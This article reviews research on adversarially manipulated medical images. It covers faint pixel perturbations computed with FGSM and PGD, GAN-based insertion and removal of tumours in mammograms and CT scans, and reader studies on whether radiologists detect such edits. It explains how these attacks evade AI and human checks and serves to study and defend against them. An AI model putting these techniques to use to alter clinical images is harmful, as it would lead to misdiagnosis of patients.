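# Whether radiologists notice adversarially manipulated medical images

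## The images, the alterations and what it means to notice one

An adversarially manipulated medical image is an X-ray, scan or other clinical picture that someone has altered to make its interpreter reach a wrong conclusion about the patient. The interpreter may be a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading such images, or an AI model that scores them for disease. Since at least 2018, researchers have made such images experimentally from mammograms (breast X-rays), chest X-rays, lung CT scans and other images. In a smaller number of experiments, they have shown the altered images to radiologists to see how they respond.

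The radiologist's response matters because the radiologist is supposed to check the AI's findings. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, treat every commercial AI tool for breast imaging as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may overrule. That arrangement protects the patient from a manipulated image only if the radiologist realises that something is wrong with the image or reaches the right diagnosis anyway.

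### How radiologists read these images, and where the AI comes in

A standard mammography examination has four images, two of each breast. The craniocaudal (CC) view looks down through the breast from above, and the mediolateral oblique (MLO) view looks through it from the side at an angle. Each view flattens a three-dimensional breast into one picture. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that strands of tissue at different depths can then cross on the image and look like a single star-shaped structure. A real structure of that shape could be a sign of cancer. The second view helps to distinguish the two, because strands that happen to cross in one view seldom look like the same structure from another angle.

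Most of the images a screening radiologist sees are normal. Wolfe reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Radiologists also read the images quickly. In 2012 *A comparison of reading times in full-field digital mammography* reported a median of 17 seconds for a two-view case, excluding the time to display the images and write the report. Many programmes compensate by having two radiologists read each examination independently, with a consensus conference where needed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this system in Germany, where a radiologist may read hundreds of images a week.

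Reading a chest CT is a different task because the scan produces a stack of cross-sections, often hundreds of them. As the radiologist scrolls through the stack, blood vessels seem to drift across the screen, while a nodule (a small, roundish spot that may be an early cancer) pops up and disappears. Some radiologists, whom Wolfe calls "drillers", keep their eyes on one part of the lung and scroll through its whole depth before moving to the next. "Scanners" look all over each slice and move through the stack slowly. Neither group looks directly at everything. Radiologists looked directly at 69% of the lung tissue in one eye-tracking experiment and about 27% in another, though the difference may be due to how wide an area the researchers counted as "looked at". Radiologists have to rely on peripheral vision for the rest, so they can miss an altered patch of lung without ever having looked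 directly at it.

AI-based computer-aided diagnosis (AI-CAD) provides a second opinion, typically by outlining suspicious areas on a mammogram and scoring them. Schiaffino and colleagues reproduce two cases that show how strongly these marks can influence radiologists. When 14 radiologists read the mammogram of a 71-year-old woman with an invasive cancer, 4 would have recalled her for further tests without the AI's marks, and 11 with them. For a 62-year-old woman without cancer, the marks reduced the number from 12 to 7. These are showcase examples, and the average effect is much smaller. But they mean that a manipulated image can lead to a wrong decision by misleading the radiologist directly or through the AI's advice.

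In some set-ups, the AI's score also determines how many radiologists read an examination. In MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial, one radiologist read examinations scored from 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. An attack that lowered a cancer's score from 10 to 9 would therefore remove one of its two readers. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used the AI as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's result, and a high score sent the examination to the consensus conference even if neither of them had flagged it. In that design, a falsely low score would remove only the extra check.

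### Three kinds of alteration

A pixel perturbation is a faint change to an image's pixel values, computed to make an AI model err without altering the visible anatomy. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three models, which detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, diabetic eye disease on photographs of the retina, and melanoma on photographs of the skin. They made all three err with changes too faint for people to see. An attacker calculates such changes using the target model or a similar one, since a perturbation made for one model often works on another.

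Lesion insertion and removal change the anatomy an image appears to show. A generative model (an AI model that produces images) adds signs of disease to a healthy patient's image or erases them from a sick patient's. The edited image is still largely a picture of that patient. *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2018) and *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) edited mammograms in this way, and *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) edited lung CT scans.

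A fully generated image comes entirely from a generative model. Because it shows no real patient to check a diagnosis against, it is hard to say what would count as a wrong one. Researchers can only test whether radiologists find the disease the model was meant to depict. In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, five radiologists first sorted 55 generated and 48 genuine chest X-rays into artificial and real. In separate tasks, they then classified genuine and generated X-rays as showing fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart, a lung mass or nothing.

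A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produced the edits in all three of those mammogram and CT experiments. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a generated image or a genuine one from the training collection, and outputs the probability that it is genuine. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to sort the images better and updating the generator to make the discriminator err more often. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. They also prove that, in the ideal case, the generator's images end up with exactly the same statistical distribution as the genuine ones, so the discriminator can do no better than output ½ every time. After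 training, only the generator is used (*Image Generation Models*, 2026).

Researchers edit a patient's image by giving it to the generator as a starting point. Mirsky and colleagues blanked out a small block of the scan and had the generator fill the gap to match its surroundings, a technique called in-painting. A generator trained on diseased tissue filled the gap with a nodule, and one trained on healthy tissue filled it with ordinary lung. Becker and colleagues instead converted whole mammograms from "healthy" to "cancer" and back. Real generators fall short of the ideal case in the proof, which leaves flaws that a radiologist might notice. In Becker and colleagues' mammograms, these were grid-like or checkerboard patterns.

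### Three outcomes that come apart

Altering a medical image can have three separate effects. The AI's output may change. The radiologist may misdiagnose, which means making a judgement about disease that contradicts the patient's true condition. The radiologist may also recognise the image, which here means correctly stating that it is not genuine. "The image fooled the radiologists" could therefore describe either of two very different findings, that they misdiagnosed the patient or merely that they took the image for genuine.

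In a hypothetical example, a woman's mammogram shows a small cancer in her left breast as a spiky white mass. The AI-CAD score for the genuine image is 10 out of 10, and a competent radiologist would recall her.

Suppose first that someone adds a pixel perturbation and the AI's score drops to 2. The radiologist sees the mass, disregards the score and recalls the patient. If asked, the radiologist would say the image was genuine. The perturbation changed the AI's output and went unrecognized, but it didn't cause a misdiagnosis, so the radiologist's failure to notice it did the patient no harm.

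Now suppose that, instead, a generator paints ordinary-looking tissue over the mass, but leaves traces too faint for the eye that keep the AI's score at 10. The radiologist finds no mass, puts the score down to a false positive and sends the woman home. This is a misdiagnosis with no change in the AI's output and no recognition. (It is not a contrived possibility on the AI's side: Zhou and colleagues found that a fair number of their edited mammograms left the AI's answer as it was.)

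Finally, suppose the edit is clumsier and leaves a faint checkerboard across part of the breast. The score again stays at 10. The radiologist declares the image a fake and refuses to diagnose from it. Only recognition has occurred, which is useful, but she still doesn't know what the true image showed. A checkerboard over healthy-looking tissue is equally compatible with an erased cancer and with a botched edit of a healthy breast. To find out, she needs an untouched copy or a new X-ray.

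A radiologist can also recognize an altered image and still misdiagnose it. If researchers require a cancer rating for every image, a radiologist who is sure that an image is fake still has to rate what it shows. In one of Becker and colleagues' two experiments, the readers reliably identified the altered mammograms but diagnosed them less accurately than the originals.

Published experiments record different outcomes. Becker and colleagues asked their readers both whether images showed cancer and whether they had been altered. Zhou and colleagues asked only whether each image was real. They reasoned that a radiologist who recognises a fake will not diagnose from it or trust anyone else's diagnosis of it. That is plausible, but we cannot learn from their study how often radiologists who took an altered mammogram for genuine would also have misdiagnosed it.

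### Measuring what readers notice

All of these experiments are reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images whose true status the researchers know. The results depend heavily on what the researchers tell the readers beforehand. In an uninformed reading the clinicians don't know that some images may be fake, and in an informed reading they do. Mirsky and colleagues ran both, one after the other. Zhou and colleagues' readers were in effect informed, because the options on their answer sheet ("real", "not real" and "unsure") revealed that some images might be fake.

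A warning probably matters. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on how people overlook plainly visible things that they have no reason to expect. In the best-known one, 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for nodules. The researchers had placed a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists failed to report it. More than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Instructions change such results considerably. In another study from the review, neuroradiologists doing routine readings of MRI scans missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60.

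The gorilla is an imperfect guide to manipulated images, though, because it was conspicuously out of place. A well-made inserted nodule looks like what the radiologist is searching for, so she will probably see it and report it. Unless someone warns her, she has no reason to ask whether it is real.

For informed readings the basic measures are easiest to explain with an example. Say that a reader views 100 mammograms, half of them altered, and sorts them as follows:

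| | Reader says "fake" | Reader says "genuine" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 altered images | 30 | 20 |
| 50 genuine images | 10 | 40 |

The reader's sensitivity is the share of altered images she calls fake, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Her specificity is the share of genuine images she calls genuine, here 40 of 50, or 80%. She called the other 10 genuine images fake, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Sensitivity is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, since a reader who called every image fake would score 100%. A false-alarm rate that seems tolerable in an experiment may be too high for clinical work. In a clinic where nearly all images are genuine, this reader would question one ordinary mammogram in five.

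Sensitivity and specificity also apply to diagnosis, with "cancer" and "healthy" in place of "altered" and "genuine". In one comparison that Schiaffino and colleagues cite, AI support raised radiologists' sensitivity for breast cancer from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. A paper on manipulated images may therefore report two sensitivities for the same reader, one for cancer and one for altered images.

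A suspicious reader will catch more fakes and raise more false alarms than a cautious colleague, even if the two are equally skilled. To measure skill separately from suspicion, researchers ask for a graded answer, such as a rating from 1 (surely genuine) to 5 (surely fake). Suppose three altered images get ratings of 5, 4 and 2, and three genuine ones get 3, 1 and 1. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as "fake", the reader catches two of the three altered images with no false alarms. If ratings of 2 and above count, she catches all three but raises one false alarm. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC.

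The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting half. The example has nine such pairs. The altered image gets the higher rating in eight of them (the exception is the altered image rated 2 against the genuine one rated 3), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. If the altered images came from the ideal generator in Goodfellow and colleagues' proof, no reader could do better than 0.5 from the images alone. The number of steps on the rating scale can vary. *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* used six levels of certainty to draw ROC curves for three clinicians, who each judged 90 genuine and 90 synthetic mammograms. Some researchers prefer a related measure, d-prime.

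The meaning of a diagnostic AUC on altered images depends on which answer the researchers counted as correct. Becker and colleagues counted the patient's original diagnosis as correct, so successful edits lower their readers' AUC, possibly below 0.5 if the edits reverse enough judgements. When Zhou and colleagues tested their AI, they gave every altered image the opposite label from its original, so a high AUC on the altered mammograms means that the edits mostly misled the AI.

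## Faint pixel changes that mislead the AI but leave the anatomy intact

Pixel perturbations leave the visible anatomy unchanged, so the patient's safety depends more on whether the radiologist still reads the image correctly and acts on her own reading than on whether she notices the perturbation.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

An AI-CAD model turns an image's pixel values into a score. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the score is from the correct answer. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to increase the loss. Both the training procedure and the attacker use the gradient, which shows how steeply the loss would rise or fall with a slight increase in any one weight or pixel value.

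The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses only the direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, describe the general aim as finding the perturbation δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while δ stays under a size limit. Here x is the original image, f(x) the model's output, y the correct diagnosis and L the loss. This limit is most often on the largest change in any single pixel. A one-step attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, +1 or −1, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount, ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is usually stronger. It takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and trims any change that exceeds the limit.

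An 8-bit greyscale image has 256 levels, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and papers usually give ε as a fraction of that range. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) used an ε of 0.021 against a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. That is about 5 grey levels, so a pixel at 120 would end up between 115 and 125.

Such small changes are effective because an image has so many pixels. Take a toy model that multiplies each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Random noise of one grey level per pixel mostly cancels out, and typically moves the total by about 0.2. If every pixel with a positive weight instead goes up one level and every pixel with a negative weight goes down one, nothing cancels and the total rises by about 50. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond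 to small changes enough like a weighted sum for the attack to work. Foote and colleagues' attacks on a model that finds tumour cells in images of breast tissue succeeded every time, even when no pixel could change by more than half a grey level, the least that alters a stored value after rounding.

### Why the AI's answer might give the attack away

In the introduction to their mammogram study, Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may easily catch this kind of attack. The signs of disease look unchanged, so the AI's wrong answer contradicts what the image shows, and radiologists look at such images every day. Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, also expect invisible perturbations to have "very limited impact" on diagnosis when medical experts are involved. These are arguments rather than experimental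 findings. Zhou and colleagues cite theirs as a reason to study lesion insertion and removal instead, so their radiologists never viewed a pixel perturbation.

The argument fits the woman described earlier, whose spiky mass stayed visible while her AI score fell from 10 to 2. But it holds only if someone looks at the image. In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every examination, whatever its score. If a programme cleared low-scoring examinations without a reader, nobody would be there to notice that the image contradicted the score.

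The radiologist must also form her own view of the image. If she opens a mammogram already marked by the AI and mostly checks the marked places, she may never examine an unmarked mass. Even if she does form her own view, she has to trust it over the AI's, and automation bias makes that less likely.

An intact image helps a doctor catch the AI's error only if it clearly contradicts the AI's answer. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) retells a hypothetical case from Finlayson and colleagues about diabetic eye disease. An insurer has to pay for surgery when the diagnosis meets official criteria, so it adds noise to photographs of mildly affected eyes to make fewer patients qualify. A doctor who looked at one of those photographs might well accept the AI's negative answer, because the true answer was a close call. The attack is therefore hardest to notice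 in borderline cases, where clinicians have most reason to consult the AI.

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, point out that a pathologist can check an AI's classification of cancer type against the slide, but not its prediction of how the patient will respond to treatment. An error in that prediction would become apparent only when the treatment failed.

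Even in a clear case, a radiologist who sees the AI contradict the image can conclude only that the AI is wrong, and AI models are often wrong without anyone's interference. Zhou and colleagues' model misclassified 30 of 74 genuine images from patients with cancer. A radiologist used to a model like that would probably attribute another miss to ordinary error. She would still recall the patient but would have no reason to report an attack, so the attacker could keep manipulating other patients' images.

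### Fine detail that networks use and radiologists ignore

The mismatch argument assumes that a perturbation can change the AI's judgement without changing the radiologist's. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) indirectly supports this with an experiment on blurred mammograms. The images were blurred by low-pass filtering, which weakens fine detail (specks, thin lines, sharp edges) and keeps the broad shapes.

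Makino and colleagues had ten radiologists of varying experience read the same 720 screening examinations and judge whether each breast contained a cancer. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 had cancer. The researchers used nine levels of blur, from none to severe, and expressed the severity as a length on the breast, from 0.17 mm for the mildest blur to 4 mm for the worst. Earlier research had found that radiologists could see simulated blur from about 0.4 mm, so most of the levels were probably noticeable. The researchers picked a level at random for each radiologist and each examination. No radiologist read the same examination twice, because the first reading would have influenced the second. Five neural networks, trained on ordinary mammograms, read every examination at every level.

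This design left most combinations of radiologist, examination and blur level empty. The researchers filled them in with a statistical model:

P("cancer") = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The term b depends on the type of lesion, μ on the examination, ν on the reader's habits with that type of lesion, and γ on the level of blur for that type of lesion. Estimating γ separately isolates the effect of the blur from the other influences. Makino and colleagues examined how readily readers reported cancer and how well their answers separated breasts with cancer from those without.

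Blurring harmed both radiologists' and networks' performance on microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks. Radiologists got worse at telling cancers from non-cancers over the milder levels of blurring, then levelled off, while the networks held steady at first and got worse at the severe levels. The soft tissue lesions were masses, distortions of the breast's structure, and areas of dense tissue in one breast without a counterpart in the other. Blurring these had almost no effect on the radiologists, but the networks called fewer cancers and were worse at telling them from non-cancers. The difference disappeared when the researchers pooled the two types of lesion.

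When Makino and colleagues trained new networks on blurred mammograms, blurring no longer reduced the networks' ability to separate soft tissue cancers from the rest. The original networks did worse on blurred images because they had learned to use fine detail that the task didn't require.

In a second experiment, seven radiologists read 120 of the examinations and marked up to three of the most suspicious regions on each view of any breast they judged cancerous. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only those regions had a limited effect on the networks, while blurring everything outside them did about as much harm as blurring the whole image. The networks apparently relied on fine detail scattered over parts of the breast that the radiologists had not marked.

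Blurring, however, removes detail in the same way from every image, whereas an adversarial perturbation adds a pattern computed to mislead a model. Radiologists who cope well with missing detail may still be distracted by false detail. The blurring study also had only 30 malignant soft tissue cases. It does make it plausible that an attacker could mislead a network through detail that radiologists don't use when they judge a mass. But radiologists need fine detail to judge microcalcifications, so a strong enough perturbation might conceivably mislead them too, by hiding real specks or imitating them. The blurring experiment could not test this.

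### Clinicians who viewed perturbed images

Experiments in which clinicians look at perturbed images are hard to find, especially in radiology, and the four described here had one to three readers each.

In a small diagnostic test, Foote and colleagues picked 20 patches of breast tissue containing tumour cells, all of which their model had classified correctly before perturbation and wrongly afterwards. A pathologist who didn't know the correct labels read the 20 originals and the 20 perturbed copies, then read a duplicate set. The pathologist found tumour in 17 of the originals the first time and 18 the second, and in 18 of the perturbed copies both times. The model had misclassified all 20 copies, so it and the pathologist clearly failed on different images. But every patch contained tumour, so a reader who always answered "tumour" would have scored 20 out of 20, and the test couldn't have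 revealed a perturbation that made healthy tissue look diseased. Foote and colleagues also call their perturbations imperceptible to trained pathologists, but the test recorded the pathologist's diagnoses, not whether anything looked odd.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues perturbed three image tiles from kidney cancer slides at 50 strengths, from an ε of 0 to 0.5. A doctor who did not know the strengths sorted the tiles by whether they had detectable noise. The doctor's detection threshold was 0.19 when the perturbation targeted a convolutional network (the older and more common design for image AI) and 0.13 when it targeted a vision transformer, a newer design. An ε of just 0.0015 cut the convolutional network's AUC for telling three types of kidney cancer apart from 0.960 to 0.429. The doctor needed a perturbation more than 100 times stronger to notice it, even when looking for noise. The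 vision transformer's AUC fell much less, from 0.958 to 0.827.

Among radiology studies, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether such changes affect a clinician's diagnosis, though its alterations are not pixel perturbations in the strict sense. The researchers passed each X-ray through a diffusion model, a generative model that adds noise to an image and then removes it, and steered the reconstruction until a disease classifier got it wrong. They tried to keep the result similar to the original but set no fixed limit on the change to any one pixel. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images when the classifier's task was to detect only atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), and for 73.8% when the task covered 15 findings. In the atelectasis task, the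 AUC of one of the three classifiers they attacked fell from 0.79 to 0.39.

Pal and colleagues present both percentages as evidence that human and machine interpretation diverge. The first supports that claim well enough. The second means that the clinician read about one altered X-ray in four differently, which is a lot for an alteration that is supposed to preserve the diagnosis. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency. Foote and colleagues' pathologist found 17 tumours and then 18 in the same unaltered patches, and inconsistency is more likely with 15 possible findings. But the reconstruction may also have changed some of the anatomy. If so, those images don't show that human and machine interpretation diverge, because the clinician would be looking at misleading evidence too.

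Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked vision-language models, which take an image and describe it in words. They altered only the background, leaving the diagnostically important region untouched, so the attack relies on the kind of separation that Makino and colleagues found for soft tissue lesions. For each of three attacks, three medical interns supervised by a senior medical expert assessed 30 images of each type, including X-rays, mammograms and skin images. They gave this attack 3.5 out of 5 for preserving image quality, against 3.1 and 1.5 for two earlier ones. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that their attack is stealthy enough to deceive human experts, but a quality rating by interns cannot show that, and a score of 3.5 suggests, if anything, that the interns noticed some loss of quality.

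It helps to put these perturbations on one scale. The conversions below assume that each ε is a fraction of the full 0–255 range.

| Perturbation | Largest change to a pixel, in grey levels | Evidence on visibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, strength that cut the AUC to 0.429 | 0.4 | Far below the doctor's threshold |
| Foote and colleagues, smallest successful attack | 0.5 | Researchers' own judgement: imperceptible |
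| *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* | 5 | Researchers' own judgement: imperceptible |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 16 | Interns rated image quality 3.5 out of 5 |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, attack on the vision transformer | 33 | Doctor's detection threshold |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, attack on the convolutional network | 48 | Doctor's detection threshold |

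The pathology thresholds probably don't apply to X-rays. Stained tissue has colour and texture that can hide noise, whereas Ghosh and colleagues note that perturbations tend to stand out on greyscale medical images. The smallest change in the table, 0.4 of a grey level, would also disappear if someone saved the perturbed image in an ordinary 8-bit format, so an attacker might need a slightly stronger perturbation than the experiment suggests.

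Some perturbations are visible. Pal and colleagues describe FGSM noise on chest X-rays as conspicuous and PGD noise as weaker but still visible, although they are comparing these attacks with their own method. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski dismiss one set of attacks on retinal photographs as detectable at first glance. According to *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, an FGSM attack on mammograms reduced the structural similarity between original and altered images to below 0.2, on a scale where identical images score 1. An alteration that large would be hard to miss. An attacker who uses a crude method or a large ε therefore gives the radiologist a chance to recognise the image as altered, but a careful attacker can avoid this, at least against the convolutional networks in these experiments.

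### Can an unnoticed perturbation sway a person?

Two experiments with lay viewers suggest that a perturbation too faint to notice can slightly affect human judgement, contrary to another assumption of the mismatch argument. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) flashed everyday photographs for less than a tenth of a second and had people choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Perturbations designed to fool several AI models at once led people to choose the wrong label more often than the same perturbations did when flipped upside down. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time pressure, showed two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People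 picked the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 grey levels.

These experiments are far from showing that a radiologist would miss a cancer. The viewers had to pick one of two answers, and a forced choice can reveal a preference far too weak to change an unprompted answer. A radiologist has seconds or minutes to look rather than a fraction of a second, usually has a second view of the same breast, and knows what normal tissue looks like. But some decisions to recall a patient are very close, and a slight influence might change them. Training might not help much against an influence that the reader cannot see. Foote and colleagues' pathologist showed no sign of being swayed, answering correctly in 35 of 40 readings of the originals and 36 of 40 readings of the perturbed copies, but a test with one reader and 20 patches would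 not detect an effect as small as the one in the lay experiments.

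## Mammograms with signs of cancer added or removed

When a generator erases a cancer from a mammogram, a low AI score no longer conflicts with the image. Competent reading protects the patient against a pixel perturbation, but here it can lead to the wrong diagnosis, so it matters more whether the radiologist recognises the alteration.

The main evidence on whether radiologists recognise such edits in mammograms comes from two groups. Becker and colleagues, in Zurich, tested three radiologists and published their results as a preprint in 2018 and a journal article in 2019. Zhou and colleagues, in Pittsburgh, tested five radiologists and also measured how their edits affected an AI-CAD model.

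### How a CycleGAN turns "healthy" into "cancer" and back

The most direct way to teach a network to add a tumour would be to train it on pairs of images showing the same breast in the same position, with and without the tumour. But *Improving lesion detection in mammograms by leveraging a Cycle-GAN-based lesion remover* points out that it is hard to find patients with images from both before and after they developed a condition such as cancer.

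Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced CycleGAN, an image-translation method that needs two collections of images but doesn't require any image in one to match an image in the other. One of their examples used horses and zebras. Becker and colleagues used healthy mammograms and mammograms with suspicious masses.

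A CycleGAN has two generators. One, G, turns healthy mammograms into cancerous-looking ones, and the other, F, does the reverse. Each has its own discriminator, which compares its output with the genuine images of the kind it is meant to imitate. The discriminators alone would not keep the patient's anatomy in place, though. G could satisfy its discriminator by ignoring the mammogram it received and producing a convincing picture of some other breast with cancer. So Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for failing to get back to the starting point, much as one might check a translation from English into French by translating it back. For a healthy image x and a cancer image y, the penalty is:

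‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

The double bars mean "add up the differences between corresponding pixels, ignoring plus and minus signs". Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120 in the healthy mammogram, 180 after G adds a mass, and 123 after F removes the mass. That pixel adds 3 to the penalty. If G produced an image of a different breast, F would have little to reconstruct the original from, and the penalty would be large. Training therefore favours edits that change whatever distinguishes the two collections and leave the rest alone.

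The networks are given no definition of a tumour. During training, Becker and colleagues' CycleGAN first changed overall brightness and contrast, then added or removed glandular tissue, which made breasts look denser or less dense. Later it thickened the skin, which can be a sign of cancer. It added and removed masses only towards the end, often placing a new one on top of an existing island of tissue or turning a large, harmless calcification into one. The researchers thought the added masses generally looked more realistic than the removals, but this was their own impression rather than a result from the readers.

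The training set had only 680 images from 334 patients. Jarrel Seah, a researcher at a Melbourne hospital who was not involved in the work, told Inside Science that this small size was the most interesting part of it (*Neural Networks Can Manipulate Mammograms and Fool Radiologists*, 2018).

The "cancer" images were also not all proven cancers. From one of their two public sources, Becker and colleagues took every image rated 3 or higher on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging reports, on which 3 means "probably benign". In the journal version, *Injecting and removing suspicious features in breast imaging with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2019) replaced the preprint title's "malignant features" with the more careful "suspicious features" and called the work a pilot study on small images. Some of the "cancer detection" results below therefore measure agreement with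 a label of suspicion.

### Small images

In the first readout, the mammograms were only 256 × 256 pixels. Three radiologists, two with five years' experience and one in specialist training, viewed 30 original and 30 edited images in random order. They knew that a computer had modified some of the images, but they did not know the purpose of the study. For each image, they rated how likely they would be to recall the patient, from 1 to 5, and judged whether the image had been modified, yes or no.

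Their AUCs for recognising the edits were 0.66, 0.48 and 0.50. With yes-or-no answers and equal numbers of originals and fakes, the AUC equals the share of correct answers, so the best reader sorted about 40 of the 60 images correctly and the other two did no better than chance. The set also offered a clue, because 40 of the images formed 20 pairs of an original and its edited version. A reader who noticed the same breast twice, once with a mass and once without, could have inferred that one of the two images was altered.

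The edits had a limited effect on diagnosis. Cancer-detection AUC was measured against the patients' original categories, so a fully successful set of edits would have pushed it far below 0.5. Only one reader's AUC fell, from 0.85 on the originals to 0.63 on the edited images (p = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance). The other two readers' AUCs went from 0.75 to 0.77 and from 0.67 to 0.69. Most of the edits apparently left enough of the original picture for these two to rank the patients about as well as before, although neither ranked them especially well on images this small.

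The preprint nevertheless concluded that a substantial proportion of small mammograms would be misdiagnosed. The journal abstract omits this claim and reports an average AUC of 0.76 on original images and 0.70 on edited ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The reader whose diagnoses got worse was also the only one who recognised some of the edits, and the most accurate on the original images. Radiologists who notice more in a small image may be more affected by the generator's changes, but one reader is weak evidence for this.

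### Larger images, where the readers saw the fakes and still rated them wrongly

For the second readout, Becker and colleagues trained the CycleGAN on images of 512 × 408 pixels, with just over three times as many pixels per image as before. The grid-like and checkerboard patterns became more pronounced. These patterns are a known side effect of how GANs enlarge coarse images into finer ones, and the researchers also attributed them to their small training set. The radiologists viewed 72 images and this time rated the likelihood of manipulation on a five-point scale.

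| | First readout | Second readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image size in pixels | 256 × 256 | 512 × 408 |
| Images viewed | 60 | 72 |
| Recognition AUC, three readers | 0.48 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Cancer-detection AUC on originals, three readers | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Cancer-detection AUC on edited images, three readers (preprint) | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.59 to 0.69 |
| Cancer-detection AUC on edited images, average (journal) | 0.70 | 0.37 |

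The last two rows seem inconsistent on the second readout. The preprint's three values (0.69, 0.59 and 0.60) average 0.63, while the journal gives 0.37. The other averages in the journal abstract match the preprint.

The most likely explanation is that the preprint's AUC values are inverted. Reversing a rating scale changes an AUC of 0.37 to 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, which is the preprint's average. The preprint used the statistics package pROC, which by default automatically determines which group should score higher. If the edits made healthy patients score higher than patients with cancer, pROC would silently swap the groups and report an AUC above 0.5.

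If that is what happened, the edits did much more damage than the preprint suggests. With an AUC of 0.63, the readers would still have tended to rate the cancer patients as more suspicious, though less reliably than on the original images. An AUC of 0.37 would mean that they gave the healthy patient's edited image the higher rating in about 63% of comparisons between a healthy patient and one with cancer.

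The radiologists recognised nearly all the fakes but, because they had to give every image a recall rating, still rated them wrongly. They knew that a CycleGAN had made the edits, so in principle a reader who saw a mass in an obvious fake could have deduced that the woman was healthy and rated her accordingly. Evidently they seldom did this and mostly rated what the image showed. A radiologist in a clinic could not rely on such a deduction, since she would not know whether the attacker had reversed the diagnosis, moved the tumour or only damaged the file.

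The 0.37 figure is also a poor predictor of misdiagnoses in practice. It measures how convincingly the edits imitated or hid disease, but radiologists free to reject images would presumably have rejected most of the edited ones.

The higher resolution may not explain all of the jump in recognition. By the second readout, the readers knew the results of the first, that the researchers were using CycleGAN, and roughly which artefacts to expect. They also answered on a graded scale, which tends to give a higher AUC than yes-or-no answers because it captures more of what a reader suspects. The journal abstract attributes the improvement to more visible artefacts and does not mention what the readers already knew. Something must have been visible for three people to score above 0.9, but a radiologist who had never heard of checkerboard artefacts might have blamed them on faulty equipment.

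Readers recognised edits from the earlier and later stages of training about equally well, although Becker and colleagues had expected longer training to produce more artefacts. The edits affected diagnosis about as much on mammograms from the researchers' own collection, which they had kept out of the training, as on images from the public collections.

### The Pittsburgh edits and the AI they misled

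Zhou and colleagues had more images and more certain diagnoses. Their dataset had 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women, and the other 918 had remained cancer-free for at least a year. They trained an AI-CAD model on mammograms from 80% of the women and kept those from 10% for the final test, where it reached an AUC of 0.82.

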